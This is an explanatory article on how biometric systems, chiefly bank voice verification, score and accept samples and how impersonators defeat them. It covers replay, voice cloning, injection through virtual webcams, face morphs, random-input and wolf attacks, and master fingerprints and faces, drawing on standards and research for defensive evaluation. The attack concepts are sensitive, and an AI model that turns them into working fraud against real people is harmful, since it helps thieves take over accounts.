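# Impersonation Attacks on Voice Biometrics and the General Lessons of Biometric Spoofing

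## How a biometric system decides whom to accept

Biometrics is the automated recognition of people from physical and behavioural traits, such as fingerprints, faces, irises, voices and gait. Most smartphones can unlock by face or fingerprint, the United States checks travellers' fingerprints at its borders, and some banks recognise callers by voice. People forget passwords and lose keys, but they carry their traits with them. An impersonator can often copy a trait, however, because photographs show faces, recordings capture voices, and fingers leave prints on what they touch. A copied, synthesised or altered sample used to impersonate someone is called a spoof. How well a system resists spoofs depends a good deal on components that its designers built to tell honest people apart rather than to stop impersonators.

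### From a sample to a decision

Suppose a bank lets a customer prove who she is by speaking. To enrol her, the bank checks her identity by other means and records her speech. The system computes a compact description of her voice and stores it under her name as her reference. Weeks later, someone calls and claims to be this customer. The microphone, which is the sensor, turns the sound into a digital sample, and a feature extractor reduces the sample to features that help distinguish one speaker from another. The comparator compares these features with the stored reference and produces a score that rises with their similarity. If the score reaches a threshold fixed in advance, the system accepts the claim; otherwise it rejects it. *Biometrics systems under spoofing attack*, a tutorial by Hadid, Evans and colleagues (2015), describes the same sequence for biometric systems in general.

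Face recognition on a phone follows it closely. According to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, the camera projects thousands of invisible dots onto the face to build a depth map, and also takes an infrared image. The phone converts both into what Apple calls a mathematical representation and compares that with the enrolled one. Apple's *Facial matching security* adds that the phone keeps only the representations, not the images, and that the reference changes over time. If a face narrowly fails to match and the user then enters the correct passcode, the phone takes another capture and adds it to the stored data, so that it can still recognize a user who has grown a beard.

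A biometric system has to score how similar two samples are, because two samples of one trait are never identical, whereas a typed password either equals the stored one or does not. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), the international standard for biometric vocabulary, gives the example of a fingerprint image, which depends on both the finger's ridges and how the finger is presented. A finger may be wet or press harder than last time, and a caller may have a cold or a worse telephone line. Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021), in *Biometrics*, review long-term studies in which face matching got worse with the years since enrolment, fastest for young people, while fingerprint and iris matching held steady. They write that good features differ strongly between people and vary little within one person. Engineers used to design such features by hand, for example by mapping the points where fingerprint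 ridges end or fork, but many systems now learn them from data.

The bank's system performs verification, which means it tests one claimed identity against one reference. For voices, this is called speaker verification. Identification compares an unnamed sample with many references to find out whose it is. This is harder because every additional reference adds another chance of a mistake. If a comparator wrongly matches two strangers once in 10,000 comparisons, and the comparisons are independent, a search through 10,000 strangers will produce at least one wrong match about 63% of the time. Operators of large databases therefore need far stricter settings, which cause more missed matches. Jain and colleagues report that in tests by NIST, the US standards agency, leading software searching a gallery of 12 million faces failed to find the right person in 5.8% of searches, at a setting where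 one in a thousand searches for someone absent from the gallery returned a false match. Impersonation is mostly a problem for verification, where the attacker chooses a victim and claims that person's identity.

### Two errors and one threshold

A verification system can fail in two ways. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of genuine attempts it rejects. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of zero-effort impostors it accepts. A zero-effort impostor claims another person's identity but presents their own unaltered trait, such as a stranger who gives the customer's name and then talks normally.

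In an invented example, the customer calls ten times and scores 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.81, 0.77, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.47. The last score is low perhaps because she was standing beside a road. Ten strangers claim to be her and score 0.62, 0.53, 0.44, 0.38, 0.33, 0.29, 0.24, 0.18, 0.11 and 0.05. Her lowest score is below the two highest strangers' scores, so no threshold accepts all her calls and rejects all the strangers.

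| Threshold | Genuine attempts rejected (FRR) | Impostors accepted (FAR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| 0.50 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 0.55 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 0.65 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| 0.75 | 5 of 10 (50%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |

Raising the threshold rejects more strangers but also more genuine customers, and lowering it accepts more of both. At a threshold of 0.55, the false acceptance and false rejection rates are both 10%, which is the system's equal error rate (EER). Researchers like the EER because it summarizes the trade-off in one number and lets them evaluate comparators without first agreeing on a threshold, but it isn't a recommendation for where to set the threshold.

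Ten attempts of each kind are far too few. A system that accepts one stranger in ten on average would still reject all ten in about a third of such tests, so the zeros in the right-hand column prove little. Choosing the threshold from the same scores used to report the errors is a subtler mistake. Hadid and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on one set of people and measuring the error rates on another.

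In practice the choice depends on how much harm each error does. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) observe that operators usually give priority to limiting false acceptances, since a rejected user can try again or log in some other way. NIST requires that a system wrongly match at most one zero-effort impostor in 10,000, and recommends that it fail to match fewer than 5% of genuine samples. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login technology, sets similar limits. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) require a component for personal devices to have an FAR below 1% and an FRR below 7% for the lowest certificate, and an FAR below 0.01% and an FRR below 5% for the highest. The laboratory has to measure both rates at the same threshold, so a vendor can't quote its FAR at a strict setting and its FRR at a lenient one. It also counts errors per login transaction rather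 than per try, because an impostor can make as many tries as the owner.

Apple says the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone with Face ID is less than one in a million, but higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. The phone requires a passcode after five failed matches.

### What the comparator measures

In current systems the feature extractor is a neural network that turns a sample of any length into a list of numbers of fixed length, called an embedding. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. *Beyond Short Segments* (2026), a paper on speaker verification, uses a common network named ECAPA-TDNN that represents an utterance by 192 numbers. An individual number need not correspond to anything a listener could name, such as pitch or accent. The system relies on where the points lie relative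 to each other, so samples from one speaker should fall close together and far from those of other speakers.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

score(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. In two dimensions, the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) point in nearly the same direction and score 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) are at right angles and score 0. The network and the similarity measure together serve as the comparator. Enrolment computes an embedding and stores it, and verification computes a second one and checks whether the cosine reaches the threshold.

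Training makes the angles meaningful. For *ReDimNet2+*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) trained a speaker network on about 8,675 hours of speech from 63,934 people. During training the network has to tell all these speakers apart, and each error shifts its internal weights a little. A network that has learned to separate tens of thousands of voices can, to a large extent, also separate voices that were not in its training data. On a standard test of 37,611 pairs of recordings, using only four seconds of each recording, the EER was 0.35%. On a list of pairs with harder impostors it was 1.06%. When the researchers degraded the standard test recordings in 26 ways, with filters, noise and compression, the EER was 1.99%, compared with 7.21% for the network they started from.

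Borodin and colleagues distorted part of the training speech with simulated rooms, noise and telephone codecs, so that the network would learn to keep the speaker's identity and discard the traces of microphone, room and line. They changed several other things at the same time and did not isolate the effect of the distortion. This training suits honest callers, but it may also help an attacker who plays a recording of the customer through a loudspeaker into a telephone. The recording is her voice with the traces of an extra loudspeaker, room and microphone, so a network trained to discard such traces should, if anything, give it a higher score than a network without that training would. This is an inference from the training method and the purpose of a comparator, not a result that Borodin and colleagues report. In the invented example, the recording would probably score somewhere among the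 customer's own calls, and a threshold high enough to reject it would reject her too.

### A second classifier with a different question

The security writer Bruce Schneier described the gap in *Biometrics* (1999), well before neural networks took over the field. He imagined a service that identifies people by asking them to mail in a Polaroid of themselves, which it compares with a picture on file. An attacker secretly photographs Alice and mails in the picture. The comparison correctly finds a match, but nothing in the procedure establishes who took the picture or when. Schneier concluded that a verifier has to establish both that the sample matches the one on file and that it came from the person at the time of verification.

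A comparator determines only whose trait a sample matches. To check whether the sample came from a live person at the time and place of capture, designers add a spoof detector, also called a countermeasure, liveness detection or presentation attack detection. Hadid and colleagues describe the detector as a classifier that labels samples genuine or spoofed and has its own score, threshold and errors. The detector needs different evidence than the comparator does. In their example with faces, it examines fine skin texture, because an image of a printed photograph has passed through a camera twice and lost detail. Such texture is of little use for identifying the face. At least in this simple form, the detector also does not need the claimed identity. A stranger speaking live in his own voice should pass the detector, and the comparator should reject him.

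Both products and research systems separate matching from spoof detection. In addition to the networks that match faces, Face ID has one that Apple trained to resist photos and masks. For voices, *ELEAT-SAGA* (Asali, Ben-Shimol and Lapidot, 2026) combines the speaker model ECAPA-TDNN with a separate spoof detector, AASIST, and uses the detector's score to adjust the speaker embedding before the final decision. A simpler arrangement runs the two in series, so a caller has to pass both.

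The second classifier, the spoof detector, also rejects some genuine customers. If it and the comparator each wrongly reject 5% of genuine attempts, independently of each other, a genuine customer fails almost 10% of the time. Operators therefore have a reason to set the detector leniently, and that reason will seem stronger the less often they see an attack.

Spoof detectors were a late addition to the standard tests, which usually measure the false acceptance rate without anyone trying to impersonate another person. In the FIDO Alliance's procedure, volunteers enrol and log in as themselves, and the laboratory later compares their stored samples with other volunteers' references. Every acceptance in these comparisons counts as a false one. The ISO vocabulary calls them "non-mated comparison trials", formerly "impostor trials", and notes that they do not accurately model how a system in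 operation behaves when real impostors turn up. Yet for a long time the data contained no other kind of impostor. In 2015, Hadid and colleagues wrote that, until relatively recently, biometrics research had concentrated on separating genuine users from people who made no effort to imitate anyone.

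## What counts as an impersonation attack

A thief can impersonate a bank's customer by playing a recording of her voice over the telephone, or by breaking into the bank's computers and replacing her stored voice reference with one made from his own voice. A spoof detector can catch only the recording, and standards bodies treat the two attacks separately.

### An attack by its goal

ISO/IEC 30107-1, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), defines a presentation attack as a presentation to the part of the system that captures samples, "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system". A bona fide presentation is one without that goal. The definition does not mention recordings, masks or synthetic voices. An attacker may use an artefact, which is an artificial object or representation carrying a copied or invented trait, but he may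 also use a dead person's finger or his own altered fingerprint.

Interference covers two opposite aims. An impostor wants the system to recognise him as someone else, while a concealer wants it not to recognise him at all. For example, a man on a police watch list who mutilates his fingertips is a concealer, so he wants a low match score rather than the high one an impostor needs. The first edition of the standard, ISO/IEC (2016), also distinguishes impostors who want to pass for one particular person from those who want to pass for anyone enrolled. An attacker trying to get into a bank account must pass for that customer, but one trying to get through an office door can pass for any employee, or use a "master" sample that matches many people at once.

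However, automated attack detection cannot infer what a person intends, as ISO/IEC states in a note to its definition of the term. In the 2016 edition, ISO/IEC adds that the difference in intent may be impossible to derive from the sample or from how the system captured it. Someone who holds a finger at an odd angle may be clumsy or may be trying to avoid a match.

The 2016 edition also used a different term for what is now a bona fide presentation. It called a presentation "normal" if the person interacts with the sensor as the system's policy intends. Researchers who assemble test data have to label thousands of samples without knowing what each person intended, so in practice they use something closer to this older definition. They count a sample as bona fide if a live person gives it as the system intends, and as a spoof otherwise. In *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection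 and Recent Advances*, Sahidullah, Delgado and colleagues treat spoof detection as a choice between two hypotheses, that the speech is natural or that it came from an attack method. Labels based on a sample's origin usually match those based on the person's goal, but not always.

### Where the attack enters the system

ISO/IEC's framework marks nine points at which someone could attack a biometric system. Sahidullah and colleagues apply them to speaker verification.

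| Point | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Presents a voice or a recording to the microphone |
| 2 | Replaces the signal between the microphone and the feature extractor |
| 3 | Overrides the feature extractor |
| 4 | Changes the features on their way to the comparator |
| 5 | Overrides the comparator |
| 6 | Changes the database of stored references |
| 7 | Changes a reference on its way to the comparator |
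| 8 | Changes the score |
| 9 | Overrides the decision |

Presentation attacks happen at point 1, and the standard assumes that the sensor is working properly. At points 3 to 9, the attacker has broken into the system itself. Someone who can write the score directly doesn't need to imitate a voice, so defending these points is mostly ordinary computer security.

Point 2 is the difficult case. The European Committee for Standardization's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) defines an injection attack as one that replaces the sample from the capture device with another before feature extraction. ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024), a proposal for an international standard on the subject, gives the example of a deepfake video that puts the victim's face on the attacker's head. The attacker feeds it in through a virtual webcam, a program that appears to other software to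 be a camera. A virtual microphone does the same for voices. This is harder on a mobile phone, where the attacker may have to remove the phone's built-in restrictions and then intercept the app's request to the camera, so that the app receives the attacker's data instead.

An injected sample does not have to be fake; it can be an unaltered video of the victim. Presentation and injection attacks differ in how the sample enters the system, regardless of how it was made. An attacker could play a deepfake on a tablet in front of the camera, which is a presentation attack, or send the same file through a virtual webcam, which is an injection attack. No screen or second lens degrades the injected picture, so a detector that looks for such traces has less evidence. Standards for injection attacks have come late. According to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing*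 (2026), the international standard should appear in 2027, and a testing laboratory has started working with the European specification in the meantime.

Speech researchers have their own terms for what a voice unlocks. Physical access means entry to a place such as a home or an office, and logical access means entry to an account over the internet or the telephone. Sahidullah and colleagues match physical access to point 1 and logical access to point 2. They call attacks at both points presentation attacks, a wider use of the term than ISO/IEC's.

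Telephone calls fit this scheme badly. A call to a bank is logical access, because the caller wants to get into an account. But a thief who holds a loudspeaker to the handset attacks at the microphone, which is point 1. Sahidullah and colleagues review an experiment of roughly this kind, in which researchers replayed speech recorded at a distance and sent it over analogue and digital telephone channels. Another thief might call from a computer and feed a synthetic voice straight into the call. That looks like injection, but nobody spoke, so there is no captured sample to replace.

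It is also unclear whether the caller's telephone is part of the biometric system, since the bank didn't supply it and can't inspect it. According to ISO/IEC's proposal, even an app on the user's own device can't verify that its data came from a trusted sensor, and a bank at the other end of a telephone line has less information than the app. The bank receives compressed audio whether or not the sound passed through the air. Anyone who reports an attack by telephone needs to describe the path of the sound, including any part through the air, because the term "logical access" doesn't specify it.

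### What a description of an attack has to include

Testing the claim that a system "resists cloned voices" requires a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and has. The bank's threat model might assume an attacker without special skills who wants to get into one particular customer's account. He has a commercial voice-cloning program and thirty seconds of her speech from a public video, can make three calls, and knows nothing about the bank's software. A test against this attacker would provide little evidence of how well the system resists one who can make three hundred calls or has a copy of the comparator.

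Das, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *The Attacker's Perspective on Automatic Speaker Verification*, describe three levels of attacker knowledge. A black-box attacker sees only the system's output, which is either a score or a decision to accept or reject. A grey-box attacker also knows some of the design, such as which features the system uses. A white-box attacker knows the whole system. Das and colleagues point out that most research on voice spoofing had assumed an attacker with less knowledge than any of these, who prepares the attack without using the target system at all and relies on a loudspeaker or speech synthesiser built for other purposes. An attacker with more knowledge can tailor the sample to the system, for instance by adding small perturbations that a listener would not notice.

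The number of tries matters because an attacker loses little by failing if the system doesn't keep track of failed attempts. If an imitation has a 10% chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in eight tries is 57%. Independence is doubtful in practice, since an attacker may improve with feedback or may play the same ineffective recording eight times.

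The method determines what the attacker needs from the victim. If a bank asks for a fixed passphrase, a replay attack requires a recording of the victim saying exactly those words. With speech synthesis, which produces speech from text, the attacker needs only to know the words and have some of the victim's speech to imitate.

ISO/IEC's proposal turns most of these elements into points, which an evaluator adds up to rate how difficult an attack is. It scores developing the attack and carrying it out separately, and covers time, expertise, knowledge of the product, equipment, access to the system, access to the victim's trait and the degree of supervision. Suppose a layperson develops a voice attack in less than a day and carries it out in less than an hour, using specialised voice software, public information and unlimited unsupervised attempts. The development time adds 1 point, and the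 software adds 2 points for development and 4 for execution. Nothing else adds points, including the victim's voice, which the proposal classes as easy to obtain. The total is 7, and an attack below 10 points gets no rating.

If the same attack required an iris image that the attacker could capture only with special equipment and the victim's full cooperation, it would score 8 points more in each phase, for a total of 23, two grades higher. The weights are a committee's conventions, and the sum measures how hard an attack is to mount, not how often it succeeds. Still, the comparison gives a fair idea of why voices are an attractive target.

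### A cloned voice without a biometric system

In February 2026, fraudsters took €95 million from Fideuram, the private bank of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), citing two unnamed sources, reports that Fideuram's then chairman received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a foreign transaction. The fraudsters then phoned, using AI to copy the voice of a senior partner at a law firm. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) adds that the chairman knew this lawyer personally and that emails with the account details followed. The chairman had the finance department send the money, mostly to China and Hong Kong. Reuters' sources said roughly €53 million had been recovered and some €36 million was missing, which leaves about €6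 million unexplained.

Neither account mentions a voice-biometric system. A message prepared a man for a telephone call, the voice on the call deceived him, and emails reassured him afterwards. This was impersonation but not a presentation attack in ISO/IEC's sense, and a better spoof detector on the bank's customer hotline would not have prevented it.

The case is also weak evidence of how well speaker verification resists cloned voices, because people and comparators respond to different properties of speech. Das and colleagues observe that developers of speech synthesis generally try to please human listeners. Some researchers have fooled speaker verification with artificial signals that need not resemble human speech. Many voices that convince people also fool comparators, but only testing them on a comparator can show this.

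### A false reference and a true face

A morph is an image that blends two people's faces so that a comparator will accept either of them. The attack takes place at enrolment. For example, a wanted man finds an accomplice who looks somewhat like him, and they blend their photographs. The accomplice applies for a passport with the morph, and the official accepts it as a passable picture of the applicant. The wanted man then uses the passport at an automated border gate, presenting his own live face.

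Embeddings help explain why this can work. Suppose the embeddings of the two men's photographs are 80 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.17, and the embedding of the blend falls exactly halfway between them. The blend is then 40 degrees from each, a similarity of 0.77. With a threshold of 0.6, the comparator would not match the two men to each other but would match both to the passport. A real network may not place the blend exactly halfway.

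*Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models* (Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes how face morphing has developed. Early software aligned landmarks such as the eyes and mouth, warped the two faces into a common shape and blended them. This method is still a strong attack and takes few resources, although generative models now produce morphs with fewer visible flaws. Some detectors examine only the submitted photograph, without comparing it to a trusted live picture.

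A spoof detector at the gate would correctly detect a live person. ISO/IEC leaves morphs out of the standard because the manipulated image enters at enrolment. But the man at the gate does present his face so that the system will take him for someone else, which is how the standard describes an impostor. Read literally, the standard would therefore count his own unaltered face as the instrument of the attack.

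### The twin

In 2017, *BBC fools HSBC voice recognition security system* reported that BBC journalist Dan Simmons had signed up for HSBC's telephone voice login and that his non-identical twin, Joe, had then got into the account by mimicking him. Joe succeeded on his eighth attempt, according to Silicon UK. UPI's *Twin fools HSBC voice recognition security system* reports that he could then see balances and recent transactions and move money between accounts, but not withdraw any. The bank had advertised each person's voice as unique. Biometric Update's *BBC reporter and his twin dupe HSBC voice ID recognition system* reports that its spokesman later acknowledged that twins have a similar voiceprint.

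Joe was an impostor because he wanted the bank to take him for his brother, even though his brother had agreed to the test. He used only a telephone. Sahidullah and colleagues note that replayed and synthetic speech can carry traces of devices or processing, while a mimic is a live person speaking naturally. A spoof detector should therefore have accepted Joe's speech, but the comparator should have rejected it because the voice was not his brother's. A limit of five failed attempts, after which Face ID requires a passcode, would also have stopped him before his eighth.

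An identical twin may be able to unlock his brother's phone by face without any mimicry. If he picks up the phone by mistake and it unlocks, that is a false acceptance but not an attack. It is an attack if he picks it up to read his brother's messages, even though the camera may capture the same image in both cases.

### Identical signals with different labels

Suppose the bank's customer has lost her voice to a cold, so she plays a recording of herself saying the passphrase. Judged by her goal, this is not an attack, because she is who she claims to be and wants the bank to recognise her. Judged by its origin, though, the sample is a replay, and the bank presumably wants live speech. The bank should still reject it, because a thief could produce the same sound with the same file and loudspeaker.

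Someone who has permanently lost her speech has a stronger claim. Speech synthesis already serves as a communication aid, and a synthesiser built from her old recordings can give her back something like her own voice. When she uses it to call her bank, she is the account holder and intends no harm, but a researcher who labels test data by origin would mark the speech as a spoof because it is synthetic. The bank could adopt a policy of accepting the clone, but her voice would then show only that the caller had the voice model, and she would have to guard that model like a password.

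In both cases the difference between the customer and the thief lies outside the sound. "Genuine" and "spoof" describe a sample's history, much as "stolen" describes a bicycle's. A spoof detector has to guess that history from whatever traces it left in the signal. Sahidullah and colleagues give a standard form of the guess:

Λ(*X*) = log *p*(*X* | natural speech) − log *p*(*X* | attack)

Here *X* stands for the sample's features. The first term is high if such features are common in natural speech, and the second is high if they are common in attacks. The detector accepts the sample if the difference Λ reaches a threshold. Two samples with identical features have the same Λ, so the detector accepts both or rejects both. If one is live and the other is a replay, it is wrong about one of them at any threshold. Das and colleagues likewise conclude that no detector working from the signal could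 catch replays that have become digitally indistinguishable from live speech.

A similar limit applies when spoofed samples are close to live speech but don't match it exactly. A deterministic detector accepts a fixed set of possible signals. Let *d* be the largest difference, over all such sets, between the probability that a live sample falls in the set and the probability that a spoof does. A detector that accepts 95% of live samples must then accept at least 95% − *d* of spoofs, which is 85% if *d* is 10 percentage points. More training data or a larger network cannot lower this bound, because they only change which set the detector accepts.

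The bound applies to detectors that use only the signal. A bank may also know which device placed the call, which can help distinguish an attack from a genuine call even when they sound the same. For the signal itself, the size of *d* depends on the attack and must be measured experimentally. Das and colleagues cite an analysis in which replays were particularly hard to detect when the attacker used high-quality equipment in clean surroundings. Developers of speech synthesis probably also reduce *d*, without meaning to help attackers, whenever they make a synthetic voice harder to tell from the person it copies.

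## Why a low false acceptance rate does not show that a system is secure

Suppose the bank's comparator has an FAR of 0.1%, so it accepts one zero-effort impostor in 1,000. That rate does not apply to a thief with a recording of the customer, because engineers built the comparator to accept her voice. It can also be a very poor estimate of how often an attempt by a thief who has never heard her will succeed.

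The FAR is an average over many pairs of people. Une, Otsuka and Imai (2007), in *Wolf Attack Probability*, define it as the chance of a match, averaged over all samples *s* that people give with their own traits and over all stored references *t*:

FAR = average over *s* and *t* of Pr[*s* matches *t*]

The estimate of one success in 1,000 tries therefore holds for an attacker who picks both his sample and his victim at random, as the laboratory did. A real attacker can choose both, and with the right access he can submit an input that no human body would produce. Even with only a telephone, he may look for customers who are easy to impersonate, or for a voice that matches unusually many customers.

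### Inputs that no person would produce

A system might measure a single feature, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. All of the user's samples fall below 0.5, everyone else's fall above it, and the system accepts anything below 0.5. Its false acceptance and false rejection rates on the test data are both zero, but an attacker who submits a random number between 0 and 1 is accepted half the time.

Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020), in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, use this example to explain the acceptance region, the set of all possible inputs that a system would accept as a given user. For a classifier *f* that receives *n* features, each between 0 and 1, the region is

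*A* = {*x* in [0, 1]ⁿ : *f*(*x*) = accept}

The space has volume 1, so the volume of *A* is the chance that the system accepts a uniformly random input. The FAR, by contrast, depends only on the parts of the space where other people's samples lie.

Real systems use many features, often hundreds, so one person's samples take up almost none of the feature space. For faces, Zhao and colleagues put the share at less than 10⁻⁹⁷. A classifier that accepted only that region would be safe from random guessing. But training penalises a classifier only for mistakes on its training examples, and most of the space contains no examples, so the classifier can accept large parts of it without affecting its measured error rates.

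To find out how often this happens, Zhao and colleagues rebuilt systems for four traits: faces (100 people), voices (118), gait (30) and touchscreen swipes (35). For each person, they trained four classifiers to separate that person's samples from other people's. Two were support vector machines, one that draws a flat boundary between the two classes and one that draws a curved boundary. The others were a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and a neural network. They then submitted a million random feature vectors to each classifier.

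In 9 of the 16 combinations of trait and classifier, the average acceptance region was larger than the EER. The worst was the random forest for faces, which had a false positive rate (another name for the FAR) of 0.03 but accepted random vectors with a probability of 0.78. An attacker who knew only the number of features and their range would need fewer than two tries on average to be accepted.

The voice systems did better on average. The support vector machine with a flat boundary accepted 8% of random vectors, compared with 3% of other people's samples. The one with a curved boundary accepted almost no random vectors. The random forest accepted only 1% of them on average, but it accepted nearly all of them for one user and about 50% and 30% for two others.

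To address this, Zhao and colleagues filled some of the empty space with noise vectors and trained the classifiers to reject them. A third of the new training examples came from the user, a third from other people, and a third were noise. The random forest for faces then accepted practically no random vectors, and its false positive rate stayed at 0.03. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the acceptance region was then smaller than the false positive rate. But the noise hardly helped against pictures made of random pixels. The feature extractor maps such pictures into a tiny part of the space where almost none of the noise fell, so Zhao and colleagues also had to add random pictures to the training data.

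The attack works only if the attacker can submit inputs directly, for example through a badly configured programming interface, because a thief who speaks into a telephone cannot choose the feature vector. The systems' use of a separate trained classifier for each user also matters. In a test on synthetic data, a comparator that used cosine similarity, like the bank's, accepted almost no random vectors but had a higher EER than the other classifiers.

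The share of random embeddings that a cosine comparator accepts depends heavily on its threshold. In 192 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine with the reference of at least 0.5 less than once in a trillion tries, but of at least 0.25 about once in several thousand. So guessing at random is not obviously better than submitting a stranger's real voice, and an attacker would do better to exploit the differences between people.

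### Sheep, goats, lambs and wolves

Recognition systems work much better for some people than for others. Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998) sorted speakers into four types in *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, a classification later authors often call Doddington's zoo. Most people are sheep, for whom the system works normally. Goats are hard to recognise, so the system often rejects them when they claim their own identity. Lambs are easy to impersonate, because the system is unusually likely to accept a randomly chosen stranger as them. Wolves are unusually likely to pass as other people, even without trying.

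The data came from NIST's 1998 evaluation of speaker recognition on telephone speech. To limit the influence of different telephones, Doddington and colleagues used only women recorded through one type of microphone. A system from MIT Lincoln Laboratory compared recordings with other speakers' references nearly 400,000 times. If all speakers were equally easy to recognise and to impersonate, their scores would follow the same distributions, but statistical tests rejected this for goats, lambs and wolves. The goats had the largest effect. Among 39 speakers with enough recordings, the most goat-like quarter accounted for 75% of the false rejections.

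Doddington and colleagues doubted that the animals are separate classes and thought people more likely vary continuously. Some of the variation may also have come from the telephones. Their paper cites an earlier study in which different random selections of speakers changed the false acceptance rate by a factor of nine, at a fixed false rejection rate.

An invented example shows what an average can hide. Suppose the bank has 1,000 customers. For 990 of them the comparator accepts 0.01% of strangers, and for the other ten it accepts 9.01%. The overall rate is

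(990 × 0.01% + 10 × 9.01%) / 1,000 = 0.1%

The bank can truthfully report an FAR of 1 in 1,000, even though a stranger who claims to be one of the ten lambs gets in about one time in eleven. A laboratory that tested the system with 50 randomly chosen customers would have about a 60% chance of including no lambs, in which case it would measure an FAR near 0.01%. The attacker benefits only if he can identify the lambs. Doddington and colleagues warned that he might do so by trial and error, or from a visible characteristic that lambs share.

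A wolf causes the opposite problem. If one voice matches 10% of the 1,000 customers, an attacker who tries it once on every account should get into about 100 of them, rather than the one expected from the FAR. Locking an account after five failed attempts would not stop him, because he tries each account only once.

### The strongest possible wolf

Une and colleagues proposed measuring the worst case directly. Their wolf attack probability (WAP) is the success rate of the best single input against all references:

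WAP = maximum over *s* of the average over *t* of Pr[*s* matches *t*]

Here *s* can be any input, including one from an artefact. The WAP is the maximum of the values that the FAR averages, so it is at least as high as the FAR. It can reach 1 even when the FAR is low.

Une and colleagues give the example of a simple fingerprint algorithm that counts matching points where ridges end or fork. At one threshold, an earlier estimate put a random guess's chance of success at 2⁻⁸⁰, assuming that the attacker submits 40 such points, as many as the reference contains. Une and colleagues calculated that an input with points in all 400 possible positions would succeed with probability 2⁻²¹, or about one in two million. This chance is still small, and a system could easily reject such an input, but the earlier estimate was too low by a factor of more than 10¹⁷.

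The other example is a finger-vein matching algorithm that labelled each pixel as vein, background or ambiguous, and counted only clashes between vein and background. An input made entirely of ambiguous pixels clashes with nothing, so it matches every user at any threshold. Une and colleagues called such an input a universal wolf. They found one for the matching step but not for the complete system, in which the feature extractor would first have to produce it.

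Ohki and Otsuka (2017), in *Theoretical Vulnerabilities in MAP Speaker Adaptation*, found a similar weakness in an older kind of speaker verification, which compares how well the speech fits a model of the claimed speaker and a model of speakers in general. Far outside the range of real speech, neither model has any data behind it, but the ratio between them can still be enormous. The system's EER was about 1%, yet an attacker using extreme feature vectors could impersonate about half of the speakers on the first try and 98% to 99% within two tries. This attacker, too, needs direct control of the features.

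### Master prints

A wolf becomes more dangerous if the attacker can present it to an ordinary sensor. Phones were an attractive target because many have fingerprint sensors too small to capture a whole fingertip, so they store several partial prints of each finger and accept a new one that matches any of them. Partial prints are less distinctive than whole ones, and every stored print gives an impostor another chance. Roy, Memon and Ross, in *MasterPrint*, looked for partial prints that match many people. They analysed 8,200 partial prints with commercial software, according to Help Net Security's *Similarities in partial fingerprints may trick biometric security systems*. Memon compared a master print to the PIN 1234, which he said is correct about 4% of the time.

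Boing Boing's *Masterprints* (2017) quotes the study, in which researchers set the software to a false match rate of 0.1%, so that one in 1,000 comparisons between different fingers produced a match. At this setting, one master print matched 1.4% of the partial prints but 10.6% of the people, because each person had 12 prints on file.

The synthetic prints in that work were lists of ridge points, not images. In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to generate fingerprint images and searched its output for one that a commercial comparator would match to as many people as possible. They ran the search on half of a set of 720 people and tested the result on the other half.

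| False match rate per comparison | People matched by one image |
|---|---|
| 1% | 76.7% |
| 0.1% | 22.5% |
| 0.01% | 1.1% |

Comparing 22.5% with 0.1% exaggerates the generated image's advantage. Each person again had 12 stored prints, so an ordinary stranger's print could match up to 1.2% of people at that setting. The generated image was about 19 times as effective as an ordinary print, rather than 225 times.

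At the strictest setting, the image matched only four people out of 360. Bontrager and colleagues considered this setting too inconvenient for ordinary use, but NIST now sets it as the limit. Results were uneven on two comparators for which they had not optimised the images. At a false match rate of 0.1%, an image in the style of a phone sensor matched 2.8% of people with the first comparator and 3.6% with the second. An image in the style of inked fingerprints matched 23% with the first but 0.8% with the second. All of these tests were digital, and nobody pressed a fake finger onto a sensor.

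### Master faces

Face comparators normally use the whole face, so master faces cannot rely on partial samples. *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020) nevertheless reported generated faces that matched many people, in some cases with data or comparators not used to generate them. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues, 2021) suggested that such faces come from regions where many people's embeddings are close together. The faces remained mostly effective in simulated presentation attacks.

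The best-known master face result came from Shmelkin and colleagues in 2021. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) reports that a single face from that work matched 17% to 22% of people at a false match rate of 0.1%. Terhörst and colleagues suspected that this depended on small test sets and old comparators, so they tested the published master faces from both research groups on six comparators from 2019 to 2021, using three larger databases. At the same false match rate, the faces matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, and their scores were similar to those of ordinary strangers.

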